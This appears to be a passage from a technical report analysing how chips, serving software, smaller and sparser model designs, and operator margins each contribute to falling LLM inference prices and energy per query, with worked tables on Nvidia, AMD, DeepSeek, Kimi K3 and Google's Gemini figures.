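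The H100 could also do somewhat better than this baseline. It has no 4-bit arithmetic units, but kernels such as Marlin let a chip store weights in 4 bits and compute in 16. At small batch sizes, that would nearly halve the weight data the H100 has to read. A well-tuned version for R1 might therefore have narrowed the gap most at the speeds where it looks widest.

### Who owns a 4-bit or rack-scale gain?

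A chip feature saves money only if software can use it. Nvidia's Ampere generation could multiply matrices twice as fast if two of every four weights were zero. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), nobody used this, because it required pruning and retraining the model. Rubin can apply the same technique to activations while the model runs. It can also decode 3-bit weights inside its matrix units, which would let the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 fit on about four chips instead of six. CoreWeave's Rubin results don't appear to use the activation technique, and Nvidia has published no accuracy data for it.

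The step from the GB200 to the GB300 shows the same dependence. By specification, the GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed, with the same 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth. Patel and colleagues instead measured up to 1.5 times the performance at 8 bits and only 1.1 times at 4 bits. They suspect that immature software limits the 4-bit result. The 8-bit gain may come from the GB300's larger memory (288 GB against 192 GB), since 8-bit weights take up twice as much space as 4-bit weights. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis reports up to 2.83 times the throughput and 2.31 times the performance per dollar. It credits the extra memory, which makes room for a wider division of the model that doesn't fit on the GB200.

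Racks need their own kernels too. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* found that B200s and B300s in ordinary servers outperformed the racks per dollar on MiniMax M3, another open-weight model. The software couldn't exploit the links that rack buyers were paying for, because nobody had written well-tuned kernels for spreading this model over many chips, and the program that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck with long agent sessions.

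Missing software for older chips can also inflate a new chip's lead. On AgentX, the benchmark of recorded coding sessions, NVIDIA claims that the GB300 rack has up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3, though the chips are the same in both comparisons. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that nobody had written the custom kernels that Hopper chips such as the H200 need for K3, and attributes part of the gap between chip generations to where engineers spend their time. Hardware still accounts for some of the gap, because K3 takes up nearly 1.5 TB at about 4 bits per weight and an eight-chip H200 server has only 1.1 TB of memory, so Hopper has to spread the model over slower links between servers.

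How much credit the chip gets also depends on the order in which the changes are counted. The MLPerf offline results for R1 make a small table, with the H200 set to 1:

| | Software of September 2025 | Software of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1 | 1 (assumed) |
| GB300 | 4.7 | 7.8 |

An operator who changes the chip first gets a 4.7-fold gain from the chip and then a 1.68-fold gain from software, while one who updates the software first gets no gain from it and then a 7.8-fold gain from the chip. The total gain is the same either way. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over the two orders. Applied to the logarithms of the gains, it assigns a factor of about 6.1 to the chip and 1.3 to software. This split is a fair convention, but no measurement could show that it is the right one.

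The rule also fails if the table goes back one more step. Ibarra and colleagues note that the kernels engineers had tuned for Hopper don't run on Blackwell. A GB300 with only those kernels would produce nothing, so the software written for Blackwell would get credit for the entire gain. Electrikman.ru reports that MLCommons attributes the 5.7-fold rise in R1's best server result per chip over a year to new chips, lower precision and software together. MLCommons doesn't try to separate their effects.

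### Vera Rubin

CoreWeave measured ten times as much throughput per megawatt from a pre-production Rubin rack as from a GB200 when running R1, but the GB200 used software from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures, which they had not independently verified, with their own July 2026 results for the older racks. Against a GB300 with current software, Rubin's throughput per megawatt was about 2 times as high at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, about 4 times at around 200, and 5.4 times at 300, where the GB300 could barely serve the model. Ibarra and colleagues think testing with R1 and short single-turn prompts may understate Rubin's advantage, since its faster memory should help more with larger models and longer contexts.

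Rubin's lead is smaller per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running one chip costs a large cloud company $3.57 an hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. A token from Rubin cost about two-thirds as much as one from a GB200 with current software at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much at 200 to 250. A company that rents its chips pays the owner's margin on top of these costs, and that margin rises when chips are scarce, so its saving could be larger or smaller.

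SemiAnalysis had yet to review Koparkar's 30-fold claim when she published it. The claim is for DeepSeek V4 Pro running coding agents at 160 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which uses costs from July 2026, lists the GB300 as unable to reach 200 tokens a second on that workload. The comparison may therefore come from near the top of the GB300's speed range, where ratios grow sharply.

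For the claim of November 2026, NVIDIA gives enough detail to check the arithmetic:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Power per chip | 3.2 kW | 1.25 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The gain is 11-fold per kilowatt, as claimed, and 28-fold per chip. But Rubin has only 2.8 times the GB300's memory bandwidth, twice its low-precision arithmetic speed and the same 288 GB of memory. Most of the ratio comes from batch size, because the GB300 handled one request per chip while Rubin handled 32. Dividing the model differently, or writing better kernels for K3, might let the GB300 run far more requests at the same speed, which would close much of the 28-fold gap without new hardware. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin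 result.

The gain is smallest when only throughput matters. In a table from MLPerf version 6.1 (September 2026) that appears to show the offline scenario, Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for 72 Rubin chips running R1 and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s. Each Rubin chip therefore produces 1.75 times as many tokens, but it costs about 1.5 times as much per hour by Ibarra and colleagues' estimate, so each dollar buys only about 1.16 times as many. An operator with overnight work would save about 14% per token, whereas Nvidia advertises Rubin as 35 times cheaper for fast agents.

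Rubin's results come from early software and should improve. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels while engineers tune new ones, so it starts from a better position than Blackwell did and may have less to gain later.

### AMD's combination problem

AMD's MI355X can compete with the B200 on hardware, but for much of 2026 its software couldn't use all of that hardware at once. Patel and colleagues tested it with R1 in February. On a single server at 8 bits, it produced more tokens per dollar than the B200 in most cases. With disaggregated serving at 8 bits, it roughly matched a B200 running the same engine, SGLang. On a single server at 4 bits, it fell behind the B200 but still had decent results.

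The MI355X did far worse than the B200 when both used 4-bit weights, disaggregated serving and wide expert parallelism, the combination large providers use. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the MI355X slightly outperformed the B200 only when it used multi-token prediction and the B200 didn't. When the B200 ran Nvidia's own engine, the MI355X matched it only at about 60 to 120 tokens a second, and only with that same advantage.

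The obstacle was software rather than the chip. SemiAnalysis and AMD both predicted from models of the hardware that the combination would beat a single server. But even with a fast 4-bit kernel for one server and a fast communication library for 8-bit data, a fast 4-bit service across several servers needs kernels written and tuned for that combination. Multiplying the gains from separate tests of each technique, as vendors and researchers often do, would have badly overestimated the MI355X's performance.

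Patel and colleagues blame AMD's priorities. They report that AMD put engineers on single-server projects that no customer used, and that vLLM's developers had no working MI355X for their automated tests. They also argue that AMD's slow software lets Nvidia keep a gross margin of 75%, which means charging four times what its chips cost to make. If they are right, better AMD software could lower the price of Nvidia's chips, and the saving would appear in the statistics as cheaper hardware.

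By August 2026 the results were more mixed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia was up to five times cheaper per token than AMD at 150 tokens a second when both ran GLM 5.3 on SGLang. But with AMD's own engine, ATOM, AMD beat Nvidia's GB300 rack per dollar over part of the speed range on the same model, and also on Kimi K3. Patel and colleagues had dismissed ATOM in February as unusable for real workloads. SemiAnalysis cautions that the speed measure behind the GLM result includes the wait for the first token, so it can penalize a system that starts slowly and then streams quickly.

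Small gaps in software still left hardware idle. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the MI355X trailed the B200 at high throughput despite having 1.5 times as much memory, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* points to kernels that AMD had yet to optimize. With MiniMax M3, vLLM couldn't move KV caches to the host computer's memory efficiently on AMD chips, a problem that a test with short, unrelated prompts would never have exposed. AMD's software lacked a function for copying many blocks at once until version 7.14.

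### The long-run trend of 30% a year

Hardware performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, according to the Epoch AI note that Gundlach and colleagues used to estimate hardware's share of the price fall. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.2 over the three years from the H100 in 2022 to the GB300 in 2025. In the February test, the gain per dollar was a factor of 9.7 at 40 tokens a second, the slowest speed for which Patel and colleagues give a figure.

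Much of the difference arises because the trend measures only peak arithmetic speed per dollar at a given number format. It doesn't count a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic. It also leaves out faster memory and faster links, though decode depends heavily on both. Dividing the 9.7 by the factors for 4-bit precision (1.5) and for links across the rack (3) leaves about 2.2. The match is partly luck, since those factors are rough and come from different speeds, but it suggests that the trend misses most of what Blackwell added for large mixture-of-experts models.

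For dense models and overnight work, 30% a year may be about right. At the fastest speeds, new chips may help even less than their specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, while memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has not improved.

A 9.7-fold gain over three years is about 2.1-fold a year. Using that rate instead of Gundlach and colleagues' 1.43 would raise hardware's share of the price fall on GPQA Diamond from 21% to about 45%. That looks like an upper limit, because providers don't replace all their chips when a new generation appears, many of the cheapest models are small enough to gain little from rack-scale systems, and some of the 2.1-fold gain comes from the kernels engineers wrote for Blackwell.

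## How much comes from smaller, distilled and sparser models?

The last two steps in the fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens were switches to small models. A smaller model is cheaper to run on any chip, with any software, because the chip reads fewer bytes and does less arithmetic per token. But the cost usually falls by less than the size does.

If the chip in the worked example runs an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, a token costs about 8.4 times less for a single request with 8,192 tokens of context. When caches fill the memory, the chip can run 320 requests at once instead of 81, and a million tokens cost about $0.06 instead of $0.23. The smaller model is then only 3.9 times cheaper despite having 8.75 times fewer parameters, because its cache per token is only 2.5 times smaller.

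### Longer training and distillation

By a common rule of thumb, a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best score from about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. That rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards:

*total operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served*

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, or 22% more. If both reach the same score, the small model saves enough compute in serving to offset its extra training after about 1.1 trillion tokens. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service processed more than that every three days, excluding cached tokens.

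Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) credit larger and cleaner training sets for most of the recent gains in what a model of a given size can do.

In distillation, the larger model can write worked solutions for the smaller one to imitate, or supply its probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token that came next. Epoch AI describes worked solutions as a way to transfer the skills of reasoning models to cheaper ones. It also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, price records based on benchmarks overstate what customers save on real work.

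### Why 18 times fewer active parameters don't cut the cost 18-fold

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Excluding attention over the context, it needs about one-eighteenth as much arithmetic as a dense model of the same size.

Memory reads fall much less, because the tokens in a batch use different experts. Given V3's active and total parameter counts, about 654 billion parameters must belong to the experts that its router chooses from, and the other 17 billion or so are used for every token. The table assumes 8-bit weights and random routing to 8 of 256 experts per layer.

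| Tokens in the batch | Weights read per pass | Reduction from a dense 671B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 18 times |
| 8 | 163 GB | 4.1 times |
| 32 | 434 GB | 1.5 times |
| 128 | 660 GB | almost none |

Operators get the full saving in arithmetic only when arithmetic limits their speed. On B200s, with caches small enough to ignore, a dense 8-bit model reaches that point at about 290 requests at once and V3 at about 5,300. DeepSeek had enough traffic, with almost 12,700 simultaneous requests in each decode group, but a small host might not. The operator also has to keep all 671 GB of V3's weights in memory, which takes at least four B200s, and move tokens between the chips that hold the experts.

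A smaller dense model could match V3's score, so a dense 671-billion-parameter model is also the wrong comparison. Epoch AI describes V3 as the best open pretrained model of its time and Llama 3 as the next best. The largest Llama 3 model is dense and has 405 billion parameters. V3 uses about one-eleventh as many parameters per token, but it takes up 1.7 times as much memory at the same precision.

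*Sparsing Law* (Luo, 2025) uses a related method to produce a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which 93.5% of activations are inactive for a typical token. This cuts the number of active units 15-fold, but the model ran only 4.1 times as fast as its dense version. Amdahl's law would give this speedup if the sparse layers had taken about 81% of the dense model's time and become 15 times as fast.

Newer models are even sparser. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. A batch must contain 3,584 tokens for each expert to receive an average of 64, compared with 2,048 for V3. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot recommends serving the model on 64 or more chips. K3 also compresses each token's data to half its width before sending it to the experts, which halves both the traffic between chips and the size of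 the experts.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast the number of parameters needed for a given score falls. They define

*capability density = parameters a reference model needs for the same score ÷ actual parameters*

They estimated it in three steps:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's error on test answers from its size and training data.
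2. They used stronger models to fit a second curve, which converts that error into a test score.
3. For each of 29 open base models, they worked backwards from its score to the size a reference model would need if trained on one trillion tokens.

The scores came from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3, so they matched reference models about three times their size. Among the best models, density doubled about every three months (the paper gives both 95 days and 3.3 months), which is a 12- to 14-fold increase per year.

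Xiao and colleagues also found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 halved about every 2.6 months, and they attribute the extra speed of this decline to better inference systems. If halving the parameters halved the cost, smaller models would account for 2.6 ÷ 3.3, or 79%, of the price fall on a logarithmic scale. That would leave a factor of about 2 a year for chips, serving software and margins together. But in the example at the start of this section, 8.75 times fewer parameters cut the cost only 3.9-fold. Under that relationship, smaller models would account for about half of the fall, leaving a factor of about 5 a year for everything else.

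Both estimates assume that the densing law is accurate, but there are good reasons to think it overstates how fast models improve. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers include test-like material in training data, which inflates scores, and that five benchmarks cover only part of what models do. Because their trend line follows only the densest models, it picks up the scores that contamination inflates most. Density estimates for larger models also depend on extrapolation, since a 9-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 corresponds to a reference model over 30 times larger than any they trained. Some of the authors work at ModelBest, which develops MiniCPM, one of the models that set the trend. Tsinghua University describes the MiniCPM series as the research team's own work.

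A rate of 12-fold or more a year is also hard to reconcile with the later price records, in which all non-hardware technical progress came to about 3-fold a year. Different tests and dates may explain some of the difference. Reasoning models also write more tokens, which the densing law doesn't account for because it covers only base models.

Other evidence also suggests that models that run on consumer hardware have become more capable. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail frontier models by a year or less on several measures. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the score of the best model a MacBook Pro can run rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis' index in 24 months.

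Factual knowledge is different. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

*accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months*

Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. The measured trend was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the paper, density has risen on reasoning benchmarks, but its results suggest that smaller models haven't learned to store facts more compactly.

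A small model may therefore replace a large one for mathematics but not for questions about obscure facts. It can look up those facts, but this adds input tokens.

Distillation also did worse in Xiao and colleagues' data than its reputation suggests. They compared several distilled or pruned models with the larger models they were derived from, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its parent. The others had lost more ability than their smaller size would explain. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers hadn't trained them long enough. The study covers only base models from 2024 and earlier, so it doesn't test the distillation of reasoning that Epoch AI describes.

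### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish gains due to models from gains due to chips on computers people can own. They divide the share of questions a model answers correctly by the average power the chip draws. The questions include 500,000 real chat prompts and 500,000 reasoning problems, and the models answer them one at a time, each in a single turn.

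| Year | Best local model and chip | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, of which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to chips. Accuracy per unit of energy rose 18-fold, with the same factor of 3.1 from models but 5.9 from chips. Energy is closer to cost than power is, since a chip that draws half the power but takes twice as long uses the same amount of energy.

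The model factor is 71.3% divided by 23.2%, so it measures how many more questions local models can answer, not savings at a fixed level of performance. It could never have exceeded 4.3, because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions. A new model that answered the same 23.2% with a tenth of the energy would have a model factor of 1.

The chip factors match each total divided by 3.1, so they probably include savings from the models. The M4 Max has the lowest memory bandwidth of the chips in the study, at 546 GB/s, and bandwidth usually limits decoding speed for a single user. Its faster answers must therefore be due in large part to GPT-OSS-120B, which uses about 5 billion parameters per token, compared with Mixtral's 12.9 billion.

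The results are also weak evidence about data centers, where batching matters far more. In the same study, a cloud chip serving 64 requests at once achieved 11 to 20 times the accuracy per joule that it did serving one.

The study's routing simulation is more relevant to costs. It sends each of 80 million queries either to a small local model or to Qwen3-235B, a large model running on an H200. A perfect router would cut costs by 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time would cut them by 59%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of this saving to model size rather than the local chips. But the large model handled only 16 requests at once, so the saving over a busy cloud service would probably be smaller.

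### Architectures that shrink the cache

At long contexts, the KV cache can cost more than the weights, and model developers have several ways to reduce it.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads. With 64 key-value heads, its cache would be eight times larger, so only 10 requests with 8,192 tokens of context would fit on the chip instead of 81, and a million tokens would cost about $1.85 instead of $0.23.

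Latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, stores a short compressed vector for each token, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all heads. SGLang's *Kimi K3* reports that this vector takes 1.125 KB per token per layer in K3, compared with 48 KB for uncompressed keys and values. Grouped-query attention with eight heads of the same size would need 4 KB.

Sparse attention stores the whole cache but reads only part of it. In DeepSeek's version, a small, fast "indexer" scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones.

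In linear attention, the source of K3's fixed-size running summaries, each head keeps a single matrix S. In the simplest form, the model adds each token's key k and value v to the matrix and reads from it with the query q:

*new S = old S + k vᵀ, output = Sᵀ q*

Because every token goes into the same matrix, old entries can interfere with new ones. If a text says that someone lives in Beijing and later that they moved to Shanghai, a query might return a mixture of the two. K3's linear attention first fades the old contents, then overwrites what the matrix holds for the new token's key. A fixed-size matrix still can't store every detail of a million tokens without interference, so K3 uses linear attention in only 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention in the other 24.

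According to SGLang, K3's cache takes about 27 KB per token on each GPU. If all layers used latent attention, it would take 105 KB. The linear layers also need about 54 MB per request on each GPU, regardless of context length, so they save memory only once the context exceeds about 700 tokens. Moonshot claims that linear attention makes decoding up to 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens.

The table applies these designs to the worked example at 140,000 tokens of context, the median for coding agents in AgentX. It assumes the sparse version reads a tenth of the cache, and it ignores the work of the indexer and the small matrices of the linear layers.

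| Attention design | Cache stored per request | Cache read per token | Requests that fit | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 key-value heads | 184 GB | 184 GB | None | None |
| 8 key-value heads | 22.9 GB | 22.9 GB | 4 | $4.21 |
| 8 heads, sparse reads | 22.9 GB | 2.3 GB | 4 | $2.06 |
| Latent | 6.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 17 | $1.10 |
| 8 heads, three-quarters of layers linear | 5.7 GB | 5.7 GB | 19 | $0.98 |

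Reading a tenth of the cache only halves the cost, because the full cache still limits the batch to four requests. Storing only a quarter of the cache saves more, because the batch can then hold 19 requests. Developers can combine the designs, as DeepSeek did when it added sparse attention to a model that already used latent attention.

### DeepSeek's price cut

On September 29, 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which adds sparse attention to its V3.1-Terminus model, and cut its prices the same day. The price per million tokens fell from 12 yuan to 3 for output, from 4 to 2 for uncached input and from 0.5 to 0.2 for cached input, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek's New Release! API Costs Slashed by Over 50%*. These cuts would lower the bill by 66% for the mix of tokens DeepSeek reported for one day in early 2025.

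The case looks unusually clean because the two models are so similar. DeepSeek says they perform on par, and it kept the old one online for about two weeks so customers could compare them. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reproduces benchmark scores in which the new model is slightly worse on some tests (79.9 against 80.7 on GPQA Diamond) and slightly better on others (89.3 against 88.4 on AIME 2025).

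But the price cut doesn't show how much sparse attention saved. The technique saves little on short prompts, yet DeepSeek cut the price of every output token by 75%. Caixin's *DeepSeek Unveils New Model With Sparse Attention, Slashes API Costs* (2025) describes the cut as part of a price war in China.

Lower margins could explain DeepSeek's whole price cut, without any saving from sparse attention. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek's new V3.2-Exp model cuts API pricing in half* gives the new prices as $0.42 per million output tokens and $0.28 per million uncached input tokens. The estimates from DeepSeek's production data put the cost of serving those tokens at about $0.30 and $0.14 per million in early 2025, before sparse attention. Contexts may have grown since then, which would have raised the cost without sparse attention.

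### Model design or systems engineering?

Sparse attention changes the model, so DeepSeek had to train the model further. But choosing a tenth of the tokens saves little if the GPU reads them inefficiently. DeepSeek published GPU kernels for the new attention alongside the weights.

K3 needed even more systems work. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists new kernels for linear attention and a new communication library for the experts. SGLang's developers also had to change how their engine manages memory. The cache grows with every token, while each request's linear-attention matrices stay the same size, so if the two had separate memory regions, one could fill up while the other still had room. SGLang can now put both in a single pool and fill it from opposite ends.

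Some design choices also overlap with savings that earlier sections credited to serving. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit expert weights, so an operator doesn't have to quantize them afterwards. But K3 has no multi-token prediction layers, so an operator who wants that kind of speculative decoding has to train a draft head.

One workable rule is to credit serving software with any savings engineers can get from an existing model without retraining it, and model design with the rest. This rule matches the tests on unchanged models and chips, but it gives kernel engineers no credit for making a new architecture practical.

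The choice of rule can change the answer a great deal. Suppose technical progress other than hardware cuts costs 3.2-fold a year, with illustrative factors of 1.6 from smaller models, 1.5 from new attention designs and 1.33 from serving software. On a logarithmic scale, serving's share is 25% if new attention designs count as model design, and 60% if they count as systems engineering. Outsiders can't attempt this split for closed models. *DeepSeek tests "sparse attention" to slash AI processing costs* notes that OpenAI pioneered sparse transformers in 2019, but that Western companies haven't disclosed how far their latest models use the technique.

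### Fewer tokens per answer

A model can also make an answer cheaper by using fewer tokens. In February 2026, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at a high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at a low setting needed about 5 million for the same score.

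That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about 3-fold because each token was nearly three times as expensive. An index of price per token would have shown a large increase. A 3-fold fall in eight months is a rate of about 5-fold a year, at the low end of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Epoch AI very roughly estimates for a given capability. One pair of models is weak evidence for a trend, though Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

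Shortening an answer reduces cache reading more than proportionally. The chip rereads the whole cache for every token it generates, and the cache grows with each token, so total cache reading after a short prompt grows with the square of the answer's length. An answer 8.6 times shorter needs about 74 times less cache reading, but only 8.6 times less reading of weights if the batch stays the same size.

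This saving applies to a fixed task, so total computation can still rise. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models use more computation partly because they now complete larger tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of whole benchmark runs, so their estimate that technical progress cuts prices about 3-fold a year already includes changes in answer length. If the cheapest models' answers got shorter, kernels and serving systems account for less of that drop. If answers got longer, as they often did when developers moved to reasoning models, the price per token must have fallen more than 3-fold a year.

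## What do companies' energy-per-query figures credit for their gains?

Energy per query is a second measure of what inference costs, and unlike a price it contains no profit margin:

*energy per query = server power × data center overhead ÷ queries answered per hour*

Better kernels and serving systems raise the number of queries a server answers per hour, so they save energy as well as money. The savings differ because electricity is only about a twentieth of a server's hourly cost, and a fuller batch makes a chip draw more power. Batching therefore cuts energy by less than it cuts cost.

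A single energy figure can't show what caused a gain, but Google has published a breakdown for its Gemini assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the assistant's energy per query in May 2024 and May 2025 and attributes most of the drop to two causes.

### Google's 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues measured power in Google's production fleet, at the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini. They included the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. Dividing the energy by the number of prompts gave 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) for the median text prompt in May 2025:

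| Component | Energy per prompt | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for traffic | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The total leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and networks outside the data center. Counting only the chips gives 0.14 Wh, so the choice of what to count alone changes the result about 1.7-fold. Counting only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centers gives 0.10 Wh, which is closer to what a benchmark would measure.

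The published figure for the "median prompt" is one model's average energy per prompt, not a measurement of a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it and found the one that served the 50th-percentile prompt.

A median of this kind can change sharply when traffic moves between models. Suppose an assistant uses one model that takes 2 Wh per prompt and another that takes 0.2 Wh. If the smaller model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls tenfold, while the average falls only 15%, from 1.19 to 1.01 Wh. Google didn't publish the average for either year, so readers can't tell how much of its gain came from traffic moving between models.

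### The split of the 33-fold fall

Energy use for the median prompt fell 33-fold over the year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to "model improvements" and a factor of 1.4 to better use of machines. On a logarithmic scale, these account for about 90% and 10% of the reduction.

The two factors, 23 and 1.4, multiply to about 32, which leaves almost no gain to attribute separately to new chips. Google's blog post on the study credits improvements in both software and hardware, so any gain from newer chips must be included in the 23 or the 1.4. Clubic's *+37%, malgré ses efforts, la consommation de électrique de Google explose* reports Google's claim that its 2025 chip, Ironwood, is nearly 30 times as efficient as its first cloud chip from 2018, which averages about 1.6 times per year. If the chips that served the median prompt improved at that rate, and the 23 includes the whole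 gain, everything else in that category accounts for a factor of about 14.

Elsworth and colleagues say they expect the gains to have come from a combination of efforts, which fit the causes in this report roughly as follows:

| Cause | What Google names |
|---|---|
| Model design | Mixture of experts, hybrid reasoning, more efficient attention, distilled models such as Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite |
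| Precision | Training methods that let models run with fewer bits |
| Serving | Speculative decoding, larger batches, moving models between machines as demand changes |
| Kernels and compilers | The XLA compiler, Pallas kernels and the Pathways system |
| Chips and buildings | Google's own TPU chips, data centers with only 9% overhead |

Elsworth and colleagues also describe disaggregated serving and KV caching as methods that large operators use, but don't list them among the sources of this gain. They don't give a separate factor for each technique, and some of the gains overlap. For example, they point out that a smaller model can run in larger batches without missing its latency goals. In that case, the same saving comes from both distillation and batching. The factor of 23 could also partly reflect shorter answers or changes in what users asked for.

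The 1.4-fold gain from utilization is just as hard to interpret. If it came only from less idling, idle machines would have used about a third of the energy in May 2024, compared with 10% a year later. But "utilization" could also mean fuller batches on machines that were already working. Growing traffic can reduce idling and fill batches without any new software.

The starting point was also surprisingly high. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt took about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues cite a measurement of 4 Wh for BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that ran without batching, so Google's service apparently used about twice as much. A very large model or machines running well below capacity could explain this, but switching to a smaller model or filling the machines better would each be a one-time gain. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text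 prompts*, Mytton notes that Google doesn't identify the models and that it announced many new ones during the year.

Outsiders cannot resolve this. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a page that accompanies its 2026 environmental report, repeats the 33-fold fall from 2024 to 2025 and notes in a footnote that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

### Why carbon fell further than energy

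Google's carbon footprint per median prompt fell 44-fold. The additional gain over energy came from electricity purchases, so it gives no credit to software.

Google uses market-based accounting, in which a company's purchases of clean energy reduce its reported emissions. On that basis, emissions from Google's electricity fell from 135 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to 94 in 2024, the two years used in the comparison. The grids that supplied its data centers improved much less, from 366 grams to 345. With the grid figures, electricity emissions per prompt would have fallen about 35-fold instead of 47-fold, and the May 2025 prompt would have caused 0.083 grams instead of 0.023.

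TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao wanted Google to use the grid-based method and objected to Google comparing a median with other people's averages. Ren adds that Google's water figure omits the water power plants consume. These are serious objections to the stated footprint, but they don't affect the 33-fold fall in energy.

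Emissions from sources other than purchased electricity, mainly from manufacturing the machines, fell 36-fold per prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Hardware is most of the cost of inference, so machine-hours track cost more closely than energy does. If manufacturing emissions per machine-hour stayed about the same, the machine-hours used by the median prompt fell roughly as much as its energy use.

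Total energy use can rise even as energy per prompt falls. Clubic reports that Google's electricity use grew 37% in 2025, and The Decoder criticizes the company for emphasizing how little energy one query uses when the environmental impact comes from billions of them.

### OpenAI's and Mistral's figures

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain how the figure was calculated or what it covered, and he gave no earlier figure for comparison, so it doesn't show a gain or what caused it. In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi counts it among the "curated nuggets of information" that technology companies release.

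In a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimated the energy use of open models with more than 200 billion parameters from benchmark throughput and the power of H100 servers. The median was 0.31 Wh for a typical chat query, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. That range is wide enough to include services with very different software.

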